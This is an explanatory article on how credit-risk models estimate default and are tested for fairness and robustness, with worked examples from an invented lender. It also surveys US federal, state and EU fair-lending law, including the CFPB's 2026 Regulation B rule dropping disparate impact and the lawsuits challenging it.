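# Fair-lending law and the testing of credit-risk models for fairness and robustness

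## What does a credit-risk model do, and what counts as unequal treatment?

A credit-risk model estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Banks, credit-card companies and online lenders use these models to decide whom to lend to and how much interest to charge. In the United States and the European Union, fair-lending law forbids lenders to treat borrowers unequally on grounds such as race or sex. The US has the longest record of enforcing such a law across all kinds of credit. Congress banned credit discrimination by sex and marital status in 1974 and added race, age and several other grounds in 1976. Regulators, courts and lenders have argued ever since about what equal treatment requires when a lender uses a formula to decide.

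Lenders test their models for unequal outcomes between groups. They also test for robustness, a model's ability to keep performing when its population, data or inputs change. How closely the two kinds of testing are related depends on how a model turns an application into a decision.

### From application to price

Lenders have used statistics to score borrowers for decades. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) credited the practice with large savings in cost and time, and noted that it was generally believed to have widened access to credit.

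A retail borrower applying for a loan provides income statements, tax information, details of assets and debts, a household budget and the purpose of the loan, according to *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from the Danish lender Nykredit. The lender adds records from credit bureaus, which collect people's borrowing and repayment histories.

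To estimate the chance of default, the lender also has to define default. Brunholm and colleagues follow European Banking Authority guidelines, under which a borrower defaults by falling more than 90 days behind on any material obligation, going bankrupt, or needing a restructuring that costs the lender 1% or more of the debt's present value, among other events. They labeled each past borrower 1 if they defaulted in the next 12 months and 0 if they did not. A model fitted to these labels estimates a new borrower's probability of default as a number between 0 and 1.

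The industry's usual tool is logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the borrower and squeezes the sum into a probability. Take an invented lender with this formula:

z = −3.2 + 2 × (share of income going to debt payments) + 0.6 × (missed payments in the past year) − 0.05 × (years of credit history)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant who spends 35% of her income on debt, missed one payment last year and has ten years of credit history gets z = −2.4, which gives an estimated default probability of 8.3%. The lender approves anyone below its 10% cutoff, so she gets the loan. With two missed payments, her estimated probability would have been 14.2%, and the lender would have refused her.

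The lender also uses this estimate to set the interest rate. Suppose it pays 4% for its own funds and recovers half the principal when a borrower defaults. On a one-year loan it breaks even at the interest rate r for which (1 − p)(1 + r) + 0.5p = 1.04. For the applicant with an estimated default probability of 8.3%, the break-even rate is 8.9%, before running costs and profit. For someone with a 2% estimate it is 5.1%. So if the estimates are too high for some group, its members can pay more for their loans even when the lender approves all of them.

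Many published models score existing borrowers rather than new applicants. The Nykredit model, for example, uses at least a year of each borrower's account balances and overdrafts. A lender assessing a new customer has only the application and the bureau file, so accuracy figures for the two kinds of model are not directly comparable.

### Ranking borrowers and getting the level right

Two of the standard quality measures depend on how the model ranks borrowers by risk. Suppose the invented lender reviews five past borrowers. The model had given risks of 12% and 7% to the two who defaulted, and 9%, 5% and 3% to the three who repaid.

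AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen repayer, as *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) explains. The model correctly orders five of the six defaulter–repayer pairs here, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. It misorders only the pair with the defaulter at 7% and the repayer at 9%. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

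KS, short for Kolmogorov–Smirnov, measures how well the model separates defaulters from repayers at the best cutoff. It is the largest gap, across all possible cutoffs, between the share of defaulters at or above the cutoff and the share of repayers at or above it. In the example the best cutoff is 7%. Both defaulters and one repayer in three are at or above it, so KS is 0.67. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the usually acceptable range. Below 0.2 the model may be poor, and above 0.8 it may have overfitted, meaning it memorized quirks of its training data.

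In the Nykredit test data, a plain logistic regression on monthly account averages reached an AUC of 0.890. XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, reached 0.894 on the same sort of variables. A logistic model that used daily balances reached 0.900, but its advantage over XGBoost was not statistically significant. On this evidence, the choice of data mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

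AUC and KS don't change when every estimate is wrong by the same factor, because the borrowers stay in the same order. But if the five risks above are doubled, a lender with a 10% cutoff approves one of the five people instead of four. The doubled estimates are no longer calibrated. In a calibrated model, about 5% of borrowers with an estimated risk of 5% default. Calibration is often lost in practice because defaults are rare and modelers rebalance their training data to give them more weight. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) describes a car-loan model that ranked borrowers well but needed recalibrating for this reason.

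A model can also be calibrated overall but miscalibrated within groups. Suppose it gives 1,000 people a 5% risk of default and 50 of them default, as predicted. If 32 of the 800 people in one group default and 18 of the 200 in the other do, the default rates are 4% and 9%. The model overstates risk for the larger group and understates it for the smaller.

The usual summary number, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between each estimate and the actual outcome. It reflects both calibration and ranking. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that assigns everyone a 5% risk is calibrated in the aggregate, but it scores 0.0475 rather than the ideal 0 because it does not distinguish between borrowers.

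### Why Congress stepped in

The lending practices that led to the US statute were badly calibrated by sex. *A Fresh Look At The Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Reizenstein, 1981) cites a 1964 study by Paul Smith of single people's credit accounts, in which 176 of 8,795 men's accounts (2%) defaulted, compared with 33 of 4,337 women's accounts (about 0.75%). Yet in 1972 the National Commission on Consumer Finance found that single women had more trouble getting credit than single men. Creditors commonly made women reapply when they married, usually in the husband's name, and would not lend to a wife in her own name. They tended to ignore her income when a couple applied, and divorced or widowed women struggled to re-establish credit. Some lenders asked women about birth control, and some demanded a sworn statement that they would not endanger repayment by having children.

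The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1974) made it unlawful for any creditor to discriminate by sex or marital status in any aspect of a credit transaction. At the signing, President Gerald Ford said that lenders still too often treated women as "second-class citizens in the credit world", according to a press release now on DocsTeach.

The act, known as ECOA, was narrow partly because Congress passed it in the closing days of a session, too late to cover every form of credit discrimination. The House banking committee gave this explanation in a 1975 report, included in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976). Hearings held after the act passed had found many refusals unrelated to creditworthiness, and age drew special attention. At the retailer Montgomery Ward, customers aged 18 to 24 were at least two months behind on 7.95%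 of their balances, compared with 1.63% for those aged 65 and over, yet many creditors discriminated against older people. Ford also backed the bill to stop foreign boycotts from leading American lenders to discriminate by religion.

The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights to the grounds on which lenders may not discriminate. They also gave refused applicants a right to specific reasons for the refusal. The amendments set a statistical standard for scoring systems only where age is concerned. A lender may use age in a scoring system if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound" and does not count an elderly applicant's age against them.

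Three other federal laws supplement ECOA. The Fair Housing Act (FHA) of 1968 covers mortgages and other housing transactions. It protects disability and family status, which ECOA leaves out, but not marital status or age, which ECOA covers. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most mortgage lenders to report their applications and decisions, now including applicants' race and sex. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, bank regulators assess how well each bank serves its whole community, including poorer neighborhoods. ECOA and the FHA ban discrimination, while the other two laws provide evidence about lending and put pressure on lenders.

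### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and proxies

Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic. The House committee found a bank that made its overdraft customers agree to write no checks after they reached 64. This is overt disparate treatment, because the lender's own terms reveal it. According to the examination manual of the FDIC (2024), a federal bank regulator, regulators can also establish disparate treatment by showing that similar applicants fared differently and that legitimate factors do not fully explain why. For example, a loan officer might overlook a late payment for white applicants but not for Black ones.

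Disparate impact occurs when a rule that applies to everyone alike burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. If a mortgage lender makes no loans under $100,000 and Hispanic buyers in its area tend to buy cheaper homes, the minimum excludes more of them. Whether that is unlawful depends on the lender's reason, perhaps the fixed cost of processing a small loan, and on whether a less harmful rule would have served as well. The idea came from employment law, and its application to credit is now disputed. In its final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB concluded that ECOA does not cover disparate impact, though the FHA still does.

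A proxy is a variable that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are closely associated. Where neighborhoods are segregated, a ZIP code can stand in for race. A lender that refuses certain ZIP codes because of the race of the people who live there is engaged in disparate treatment. The case is harder when a lender uses ZIP codes in a model only because they help predict default. The effect on applicants may be much the same, but without intent a legal challenge would ordinarily have to rest on disparate impact, so the dispute over that doctrine matters a great deal in such cases.

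### Three things "robust" can mean

Risk managers usually take robustness to mean that a model still works when the population changes. A lender fits a model to past borrowers and applies it to later ones, who live in a different economy. When Brunholm and colleagues applied their model, fitted to 2017–2019 data, to borrowers from 2021–2024, its AUC fell from 0.8996 to 0.8901. Its Brier score improved from 0.0076 to 0.0062, most likely because defaults were rarer in the later years, so whether a model seems robust can depend on the measure. The car-loan model's KS fell more on later data than that of the bank's existing model, but stayed higher. It went from 47.8 to 44.9 (on a scale of 100), while the existing model's went from 41.9 to 41.3.

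Robustness to errors or small changes in inputs is a separate matter. Suppose the credit bureau mistakenly adds a second missed payment, which belongs to someone with a similar name, to the file of the applicant at 8.3%. Her estimate rises to 14.2% and the lender refuses the loan. The same mistake raises the estimate for someone at 2% to about 3.6%, so that person still gets the loan but at a slightly higher price. Errors like this do the most harm to applicants near the cutoff.

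A model can also be tested for robustness to a change in a protected characteristic, for example by changing only the applicant's recorded sex and checking whether the estimated risk changes. The invented formula passes this test because it doesn't use sex. But suppose the applicant's ten years of borrowing had all been in her husband's name, as creditors once preferred. Her own credit history would be zero years long, z would be −1.9, and her estimated risk would be 13%. The lender would refuse her but approve a husband with the same debts, the same missed payment and the ten years of history. Whether the model is robust in this sense depends on whether the test changes only recorded sex or also the things that sex has influenced, such as the length of her credit history.

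The invented lender now has 10,000 applicants, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B, the protected group. It applies the same 10% cutoff to all of them and approves 60% of A (4,800 people) and 42% of B (840 people). Nothing in those figures is disparate treatment on its face. The gap could reflect a real difference in default risk, or risk estimates that are too high for B. Loan records can only partly distinguish these explanations, because the lender will learn how the 840 approved B applicants repay but not how the 1,160 it refused would have repaid.

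## What does US federal law forbid after the 2026 rule change?

The invented lender approved 60% of its group A applicants and 42% of group B. Whether federal law allows that gap now depends partly on the type of credit. A refused mortgage applicant can challenge the lender's rules under the FHA without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. For car loans and credit cards, a refused applicant has only ECOA, which the CFPB's Regulation B has limited to intentional discrimination since July 21, 2026. No court has yet decided whether the CFPB read the statute correctly.

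### Intentional discrimination

Both statutes forbid disparate treatment in loan approval and pricing, and neither side in the current dispute questions that.

A lender can break these rules even if it has no hostility toward a group and its statistics are right. The 1964 study of single people's credit accounts found that men defaulted more than twice as often as women, but a lender still may not give women a better score because they are women. Under Regulation B, age is the only protected characteristic that a scoring system may use as a variable.

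The ban also covers the deliberate use of a proxy, as when a lender avoids certain ZIP codes because of who lives there. It ordinarily doesn't cover a model that uses ZIP codes only because they help predict default.

A harder case in between is a lender that tests its model, learns that ZIP code works largely as a stand-in for race, and keeps using ZIP code because it improves the predictions. In a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent requires acting because of the effect on a group, not just knowing about it. That was a constitutional case, but if courts apply the same standard to ECOA, this lender has probably not committed disparate treatment.

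### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Disparate impact was meant for cases where nobody can show intent to discriminate. It comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black than white workers, and the company could not show that they had much to do with the work. The Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination, forbade the requirements regardless of the company's intent.

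Such cases now have three steps. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) added a version of these steps to its FHA regulations in 2013 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). Suppose the invented lender makes mortgages and turns away anyone with less than three years of credit history.

The applicant first names a rule and shows that it causes a disparity. This rule excludes 800 of the 8,000 applicants in group A (10%) and 500 of the 2,000 in group B (25%). The overall gap in approval rates alone would not be enough, because it could come from many rules and many differences between applicants. In 2015 the Supreme Court required a link between a particular policy and the disparity, partly so that companies would not adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits.

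The lender then has to justify the rule. It might show that before it adopted the rule, 8% of borrowers with less than three years of history defaulted, compared with 4% of everyone else. Avoiding those losses is a legitimate business purpose. A lender that had copied the cutoff from a competitor would have more trouble justifying it.

If the lender succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose. For example, the lender could accept a short credit history from anyone with two years of on-time rent payments. That rule would exclude 560 applicants in group A (7%) and 240 in group B (12%). If the 500 additional people it accepts default at 4%, like other borrowers, the lender has little defense for the old rule. If they default at 7%, the alternative does not control losses as well, and the lender probably wins.

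In most real disputes, the two sides will disagree about how much extra risk an alternative can carry and still serve the purpose equally well. The developer of a credit-risk model usually has a sound answer at the second step, because the model does predict default. The doctrine still matters for these models because the question at the third step is whether a different model would have predicted about as well and excluded fewer people.

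### What the CFPB removed and added

From 1977 until 2026, Regulation B applied this reasoning to all credit. It stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", modeled on *Griggs*, to govern decisions about creditworthiness. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed ending the use of this test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and published the rule as proposed on April 22, 2026.

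The CFPB replaced the sentence about Congress's intention with a statement that ECOA contains no effects test, and it rewrote the official commentary. A neutral lending criterion now violates ECOA only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or used it to help or harm people with that characteristic. A lender would still be liable for avoiding ZIP codes because of who lives there, but not for using ZIP codes in a model only to predict default.

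The old commentary warned that even neutral factors in a credit-scoring system could be challenged under the effects test. The CFPB deleted that warning but kept an older passage, which states that scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment, except perhaps when a loan officer also exercises discretion. A lender whose model is fully automated and uses no protected characteristic as an input therefore faces little risk under Regulation B, unless someone can show that it chose a particular variable in order to discriminate.

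Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance, but the agency declined to put such guidance in a regulation. Others asked it to rule that a statistical imbalance alone can't prove disparate treatment, and the CFPB left that question to the courts. A large unexplained gap may therefore still serve as evidence of intent to discriminate, although it no longer violates Regulation B by itself.

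The rule also narrowed Regulation B's long-standing ban on discouraging people, on prohibited grounds, from applying for credit. The old commentary extended the ban to "acts or practices". It now covers only words and images that would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. A sign offering credit only to people under 65 would still be banned, but a decision to advertise only in white neighborhoods probably would not be. Another change bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which ECOA allows for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit.

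The agency accepted that some people may now be more likely to be refused credit or to pay more for it. It expected the harm to be limited because the FHA and state laws still apply. That is reasonable for mortgages, but the FHA doesn't cover credit cards, car loans or student loans, so for those, whether the harm is limited depends on the borrower's state.

### Does ECOA's wording cover unintended effects?

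The CFPB presented the change as legally required, writing, "Policy cannot override the law." The legal question depends on a few phrases in ECOA and related statutes, and the Supreme Court has already ruled on most of those phrases.

| Provision | Key words | Does it cover disparate impact? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title VII, section 703(a)(2): employment | "otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee" | Yes (*Griggs*, 1971) |
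| Age Discrimination in Employment Act, section 4(a)(1) | "otherwise discriminate against any individual" | No (*Smith v. City of Jackson*, 2005) |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act, section 4(a)(2) | "otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee" | Yes (*Smith*, 2005) |
| Title VI, section 601: federally funded programs | "on the ground of race, color, or national origin" | No (*Alexander v. Sandoval*, 2001) |
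| FHA, section 804(a): sale and rental | "otherwise make unavailable or deny" | Yes (*Inclusive Communities*, 2015) |
| FHA, section 805(a): home loans | "discriminate against any person in making available such a transaction" | Yes (*Inclusive Communities*, 2015) |
| ECOA, section 701(a)(1): all credit | "discriminate against any applicant", "on the basis of" | Undecided |

The CFPB's best argument rests on the statutory wording shown in the table. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, the Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's state of mind, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The phrases "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable" refer to consequences, and ECOA has no similar wording. Its ban looks much more like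 section 4(a)(1) of the age law, which the justices read as covering only intentional discrimination.

Opponents answer that ECOA does have such language. In *Griggs* the Court condemned barriers that discriminate "on the basis of" race, and Congress used the same words in ECOA three years later. They add that the same section of ECOA uses "because" for public-assistance income and the exercise of consumer rights, which suggests that the two phrases mean different things. This is a fairly weak argument. The CFPB points out that the Court used "because of" and "on the basis of" interchangeably in *Griggs*, and that "on the basis of" would have been awkward grammar in the later clauses.

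Section 805(a) of the FHA is a much bigger problem for the CFPB. It is the FHA's own lending provision, its wording is much like ECOA's, and the CFPB agrees that it contains no effects language. Yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. If the lack of effects language were decisive, the Court should have held the opposite.

The CFPB has two replies. First, the Court gave little explanation for this part of its ruling beyond citing *Board of Education v. Harris* (1979), a case about a school-aid law. That law had a plain ban on discrimination next to a clause about disproportionate effects, and the Court read the two together. Second, section 805 has an exemption that lets property appraisers consider factors other than race, sex and the other protected characteristics. An appraiser who marks down a house because of its local schools has not acted on race, so the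 exemption would be pointless if the FHA banned only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, allow things that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status for certain purposes or using age in a sound scoring system.

The distinction is serious, but the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after it first enacted section 805. A court could reasonably doubt that this later exemption explains why section 805's ban on lending discrimination covers unintended effects while a similar ban in ECOA does not.

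### The Senate report and the fifty years that followed

The opponents' other strong evidence is the legislative history. When Congress expanded ECOA in 1976, the Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" as well as motives. The committee cited *Griggs* and a later employment case, *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), as guides, especially on who must prove what. The Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation B at the time, relied on this history when it adopted the effects test in 1977. It did not analyze the statute's text, and the CFPB considers that the original mistake.

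Supporters of the new rule correctly object that Congress never voted on the committee report. They also object that the report came two years after Congress wrote the ban on discrimination in 1974. The second objection is weaker than it seems, because the committee was describing the bill that became the present law. By the CFPB's own account, Congress reenacted the whole of ECOA in 1976.

A provision on punitive damages gives the opponents some further support. It requires courts to consider "the extent to which the creditor's failure of compliance was intentional", which would be odd if every violation were intentional. The CFPB answers that the phrase may distinguish degrees of intent, from deliberate to reckless.

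The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) also cites the long record since then. The Federal Reserve restated the effects test in 1985, and in 1994 the Justice Department, HUD and six other federal bodies jointly recognized disparate-impact claims under ECOA. Bills in 1995 and 1997 would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination, but Congress passed neither. However, bills fail for many reasons, and the Supreme Court has warned against treating congressional inaction as approval.

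According to the CFPB, only two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA covers disparate impact. The Ninth Circuit did so in 1982, in a case about a widow whose card American Express had canceled after her husband's death. The Fifth Circuit followed in 1987, though the Supreme Court later vacated its judgment on other grounds. Neither court examined the statute's text closely. The Sixth Circuit in 2005 and the District of Columbia Circuit in 2006 assumed that ECOA covers disparate impact without deciding the question. By contrast, all nine appeals courts that had considered disparate impact under the FHA had accepted it by the time Congress amended that law in 1988, and the Supreme Court gave this weight in 2015.

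The CFPB also made a constitutional argument. It said that lenders afraid of disparate-impact suits will adjust their decisions by race, which the guarantee of equal protection forbids, and it cited the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions. Opponents reply that universities have a fixed number of places, while lending to one person need not mean refusing another. The 2015 decision is also a problem for the CFPB here, because the Court recognized the danger and responded by limiting the doctrine rather than abandoning it, for example by requiring plaintiffs to identify a policy that causes the disparity.

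The wording of ECOA favors the CFPB, while section 805(a) and the 1976 Senate report favor its opponents. A judge who relies only on the text will probably side with the agency, but one who asks what Congress meant by "discriminate" five years after *Griggs* may well not. The current Supreme Court leans toward the text-based approach. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, forecasts that the Court's conservative majority could well rule out disparate impact under ECOA, but the Court has never taken up the question.

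### How federal agencies have changed course

The rule is part of a wider policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", which President Donald Trump set out in Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. The order directs agencies to give such cases low priority and to review pending ones, including those under ECOA and the FHA. An executive order binds the agencies that bring cases, but it can't repeal a statute or stop a borrower from suing.

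The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact, and the FDIC removed the subject from its examination manual in August. Examiners still check for disparate treatment. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, ended its own disparate-impact enforcement in August 2026 (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

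A refused applicant sees only her own file, but examiners can ask for everyone's, so they are best placed to notice that a lender's rule excludes one group more than another. Mortgages are a partial exception, since lenders publish data on their applications.

HUD is further behind, and its existing disparate-impact regulations remain in force because it had issued no final FHA rule by the fall. The department has issued three final rules on the question since 2013. In January, HUD (2026) proposed deleting the regulations and leaving the subject to the courts. In August, HUD (2026) reopened the comment period for 60 days and proposed similar deletions from its regulations on federally funded programs, following a Justice Department rule of December 2025.

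According to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), HUD is already giving priority to claims of intentional discrimination and has revoked guidance that it considered inconsistent with the FHA. Even under a final rule, plaintiffs could still bring disparate-impact claims under the FHA, because the Supreme Court has held that the statute allows them and HUD can't overrule the Court. Judges would have to work out the details of the three steps without HUD's regulation.

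### The lawsuits against the rule

On May 27, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance, a nonprofit, sued the CFPB in the federal district court in Washington. Its co-plaintiffs are the nonprofit Rise Economy and two companies that test lenders' models, BLDS and SolasAI. The two companies claim they lost business because of the rule.

The plaintiffs argue that the CFPB misread ECOA and followed a flawed process in making the rule. The agency allowed 32 days for comments, over the Thanksgiving holiday, and by their account identified no concrete problem with the old regulation. It acknowledged that it had no data to estimate how much lenders would save. It also acknowledged that some consumers might be refused credit or charged more, but the plaintiffs go too far in claiming it admitted that credit discrimination would probably increase.

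The plaintiffs also contend that Russell Vought, the acting director who signed the rule, had no lawful authority to run the CFPB. The court could strike down the rule on that ground or on the procedural ones without deciding what ECOA means. The old Regulation B would then return, but lenders could still argue in later cases that it was wrong.

The rule took effect on schedule because the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction. Judge Beryl Howell's timetable for written arguments runs to January 12, 2027, so a ruling before then is unlikely. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the losing side will probably appeal. The appeal would go to the District of Columbia Circuit, which may be a difficult court for the plaintiffs. In a 2006 case brought by Hispanic farmers who had sought federal farm loans, that court pointed out that ECOA contains no effects language.

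In a second suit, the National Urban League, a civil rights organization, and an association of Massachusetts community development groups are challenging the same three changes in the federal court in Massachusetts. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit on October 29, 2026, in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Appeals from that court go to the First Circuit, which is not among the appeals courts the CFPB lists as having addressed the question. If the two circuits disagree, the Supreme Court is much more likely to step in. Both cases are still pending.

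### What borrowers can still sue over

Disparate treatment remains unlawful for every kind of credit, and both regulators and borrowers can enforce the ban. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the FHA. State attorneys general also have their own powers. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen of them issued guidance in September stating that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending, remain enforceable.

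Private disparate-impact suits under ECOA are also still possible. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes, so judges must now decide independently what ECOA covers, whatever Regulation B states. In California and the eight other states of the Ninth Circuit, a borrower can also cite the 1982 ruling. *Loper Bright* can also help lenders, because judges owe no deference to the Federal Reserve's 1977 reading either, although some of the rule's opponents argue that an interpretation made so soon after the law was passed deserves special weight.

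ECOA also gives a defense to a lender that acted in good faith in conformity with an official regulation, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. A lender sued over a credit decision made after July 21, 2026 would invoke this defense, but whether a lender "conforms" to a regulation merely by doing something the regulation no longer forbids is open to argument. The defense is much weaker for earlier decisions, because Regulation B still included the effects test then.

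Time limits also matter to a lender deciding how far to rely on the new policy. Borrowers and the government generally have five years to sue under ECOA, while private suits under the FHA must usually begin within two. An applicant refused a car loan on December 1, 2026 can sue until December 1, 2031, almost three years after the current presidential term ends. By then a new CFPB director could have restored the effects test and reopened the lender's old files. The good-faith defense would then be the lender's main protection for decisions made while the new policy was in force.

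## What do US states and the European Union require?

An applicant refused a car loan because of a neutral rule can no longer rely on Regulation B, but she may still have a claim under state law, depending on where she lives. The law is more settled in the European Union, where the directives on race and sex discrimination explicitly ban unjustified indirect discrimination.

### Why the CFPB's rule stops at federal law

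ECOA overrides a state's credit-discrimination law only where the two are inconsistent, and the CFPB cannot treat a state law as inconsistent if that law gives applicants more protection. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) names New Jersey, Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois as states where officials may still be able to challenge a lender over the effects of its practices.

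States have less power over national banks than over other lenders. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New York's attorney general could sue national banks under state fair-lending law but could not demand their records on his own authority. This limit makes it harder for states to find disparities in national banks' lending.

### Massachusetts: discrimination as an unfair business practice

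Chapter 93A, the Massachusetts consumer-protection statute, bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The state's April 2024 *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection* describes how the statute applies to automated lending. Chapter 151B, the state's anti-discrimination law, covers algorithms that have the "purpose or effect" of disadvantaging a protected group, and violating it may also count as an unfair practice under Chapter 93A.

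The advisory also treats it as unfair to offer or use an AI system that isn't robust enough to work as well in the real world as in testing. On this reading, a lender that kept using a model after its borrowers had changed too much for its predictions to stay accurate could be liable even if protected groups fared no worse than others. The advisory is guidance, though, and a court need not follow it.

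In its 2025 *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the student lender Earnest, the Massachusetts Attorney General's office alleged that a variable in Earnest's model had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. The office claimed that this violated ECOA, and therefore Chapter 93A, and that it was also an unfair practice under Chapter 93A independently of ECOA. The CFPB's rule weakens the ECOA claim for later lending decisions but does not affect the independent Chapter 93A claim. The office also alleged that failing to test the models for disparate impact was itself unfair. Earnest settled while denying the allegations, so no court ruled on these claims.

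The Massachusetts General Court's *Discrimination in residential mortgage loans on basis of location of property* also bars mortgage lenders from refusing or pricing certain home loans by location if the basis is arbitrary or unsupported by a reasonable analysis of lending risk. A lender that uses ZIP codes in a mortgage model therefore needs evidence that they predict losses, even if it does not intend to discriminate.

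### New Jersey: the lender has to rule out alternatives

New Jersey's rules are far more specific. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) explain how the state's Law Against Discrimination, which is older than the federal civil rights acts, applies to neutral practices. The rules took effect on December 15, 2025, eight months after the president's order against disparate-impact liability. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD* (2025), the state maintains that they codify existing law and add no new liability.

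Under New Jersey law, a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group is unlawful unless it is necessary for a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest" and no less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest. The main difference from federal law is that the mortgage lender has to show that no such alternative exists, whereas in a federal mortgage case the applicant has to show that one does.

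Under the FHA, an applicant challenging the invented lender's requirement of at least three years of credit history had to propose accepting on-time rent payments instead. In New Jersey, the lender would have to explain why it hadn't used an alternative like that. The rules let it do this by identifying the options it considered and why it chose the one it did. Both sides need empirical evidence, so the lender's best defense is a record, made while building the model, of the other versions it tried and how each performed.

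The rules put this burden on the complainant in employment, public accommodations and contracting cases, and on the defendant in housing and housing-finance cases. They don't specify who carries it for other consumer credit, such as car loans or credit cards.

Several other provisions matter to a lender with an automated model:

- A complainant can challenge a policy before anyone has been refused, if the lender has approved or announced it and there is evidence that it will have a disparate impact. Internal debate about a policy is safe.
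- A lender that buys its model must take reasonable steps to ensure that the vendor's system complies. "The vendor built it" is no defense.
- The protected characteristics include sexual orientation, gender identity, disability, genetic information and military service. Few lenders hold data on most of these, so testing for them would be hard.
- Mortgage lenders may still check credit history where a federal loan program requires it, including the minimum scores for Federal Housing Administration loans.

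The division's examples of automated tools all come from hiring. According to one, a tool that the employer hasn't adequately tested may have a disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor expects the division to treat lending tools the same way, which is plausible, but the rules don't require lenders to test them.

### Colorado repeals its duty before it starts

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies that build or use "high-risk" systems, including those for lending decisions, to take reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". Lenders would have had to look for discrimination before anyone complained.

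Colorado's AI act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. The department argued that requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact forces them to discriminate by race and sex, and so violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act while the legislature rewrote it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

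| | 2024 act (never in force) | SB 26-189 (from January 1, 2027) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care | None; existing discrimination law applies |
| Impact assessments and risk-management program | Required | Not required |
| Banks and credit unions | Largely exempt | Covered |
| Notice that the lender uses an automated system | Required | Required |
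| After an unfavorable decision | A way to challenge it | Explanation, correction of data, human review |

Colorado's new law may well mean more work for a bank than the act it replaced, although the repeal is usually described as a retreat (table, third row). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the old act exempted many of the institutions that make lending decisions.

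Colorado's SB 26-189 applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result. A credit score that determines approval or price clearly qualifies. The lender must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such a system, and a prominent notice on its application page is enough. Within 30 days of a refusal, it must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language and explain the applicant's rights. It can use its federal adverse action notice for this if the notice also contains what Colorado requires.

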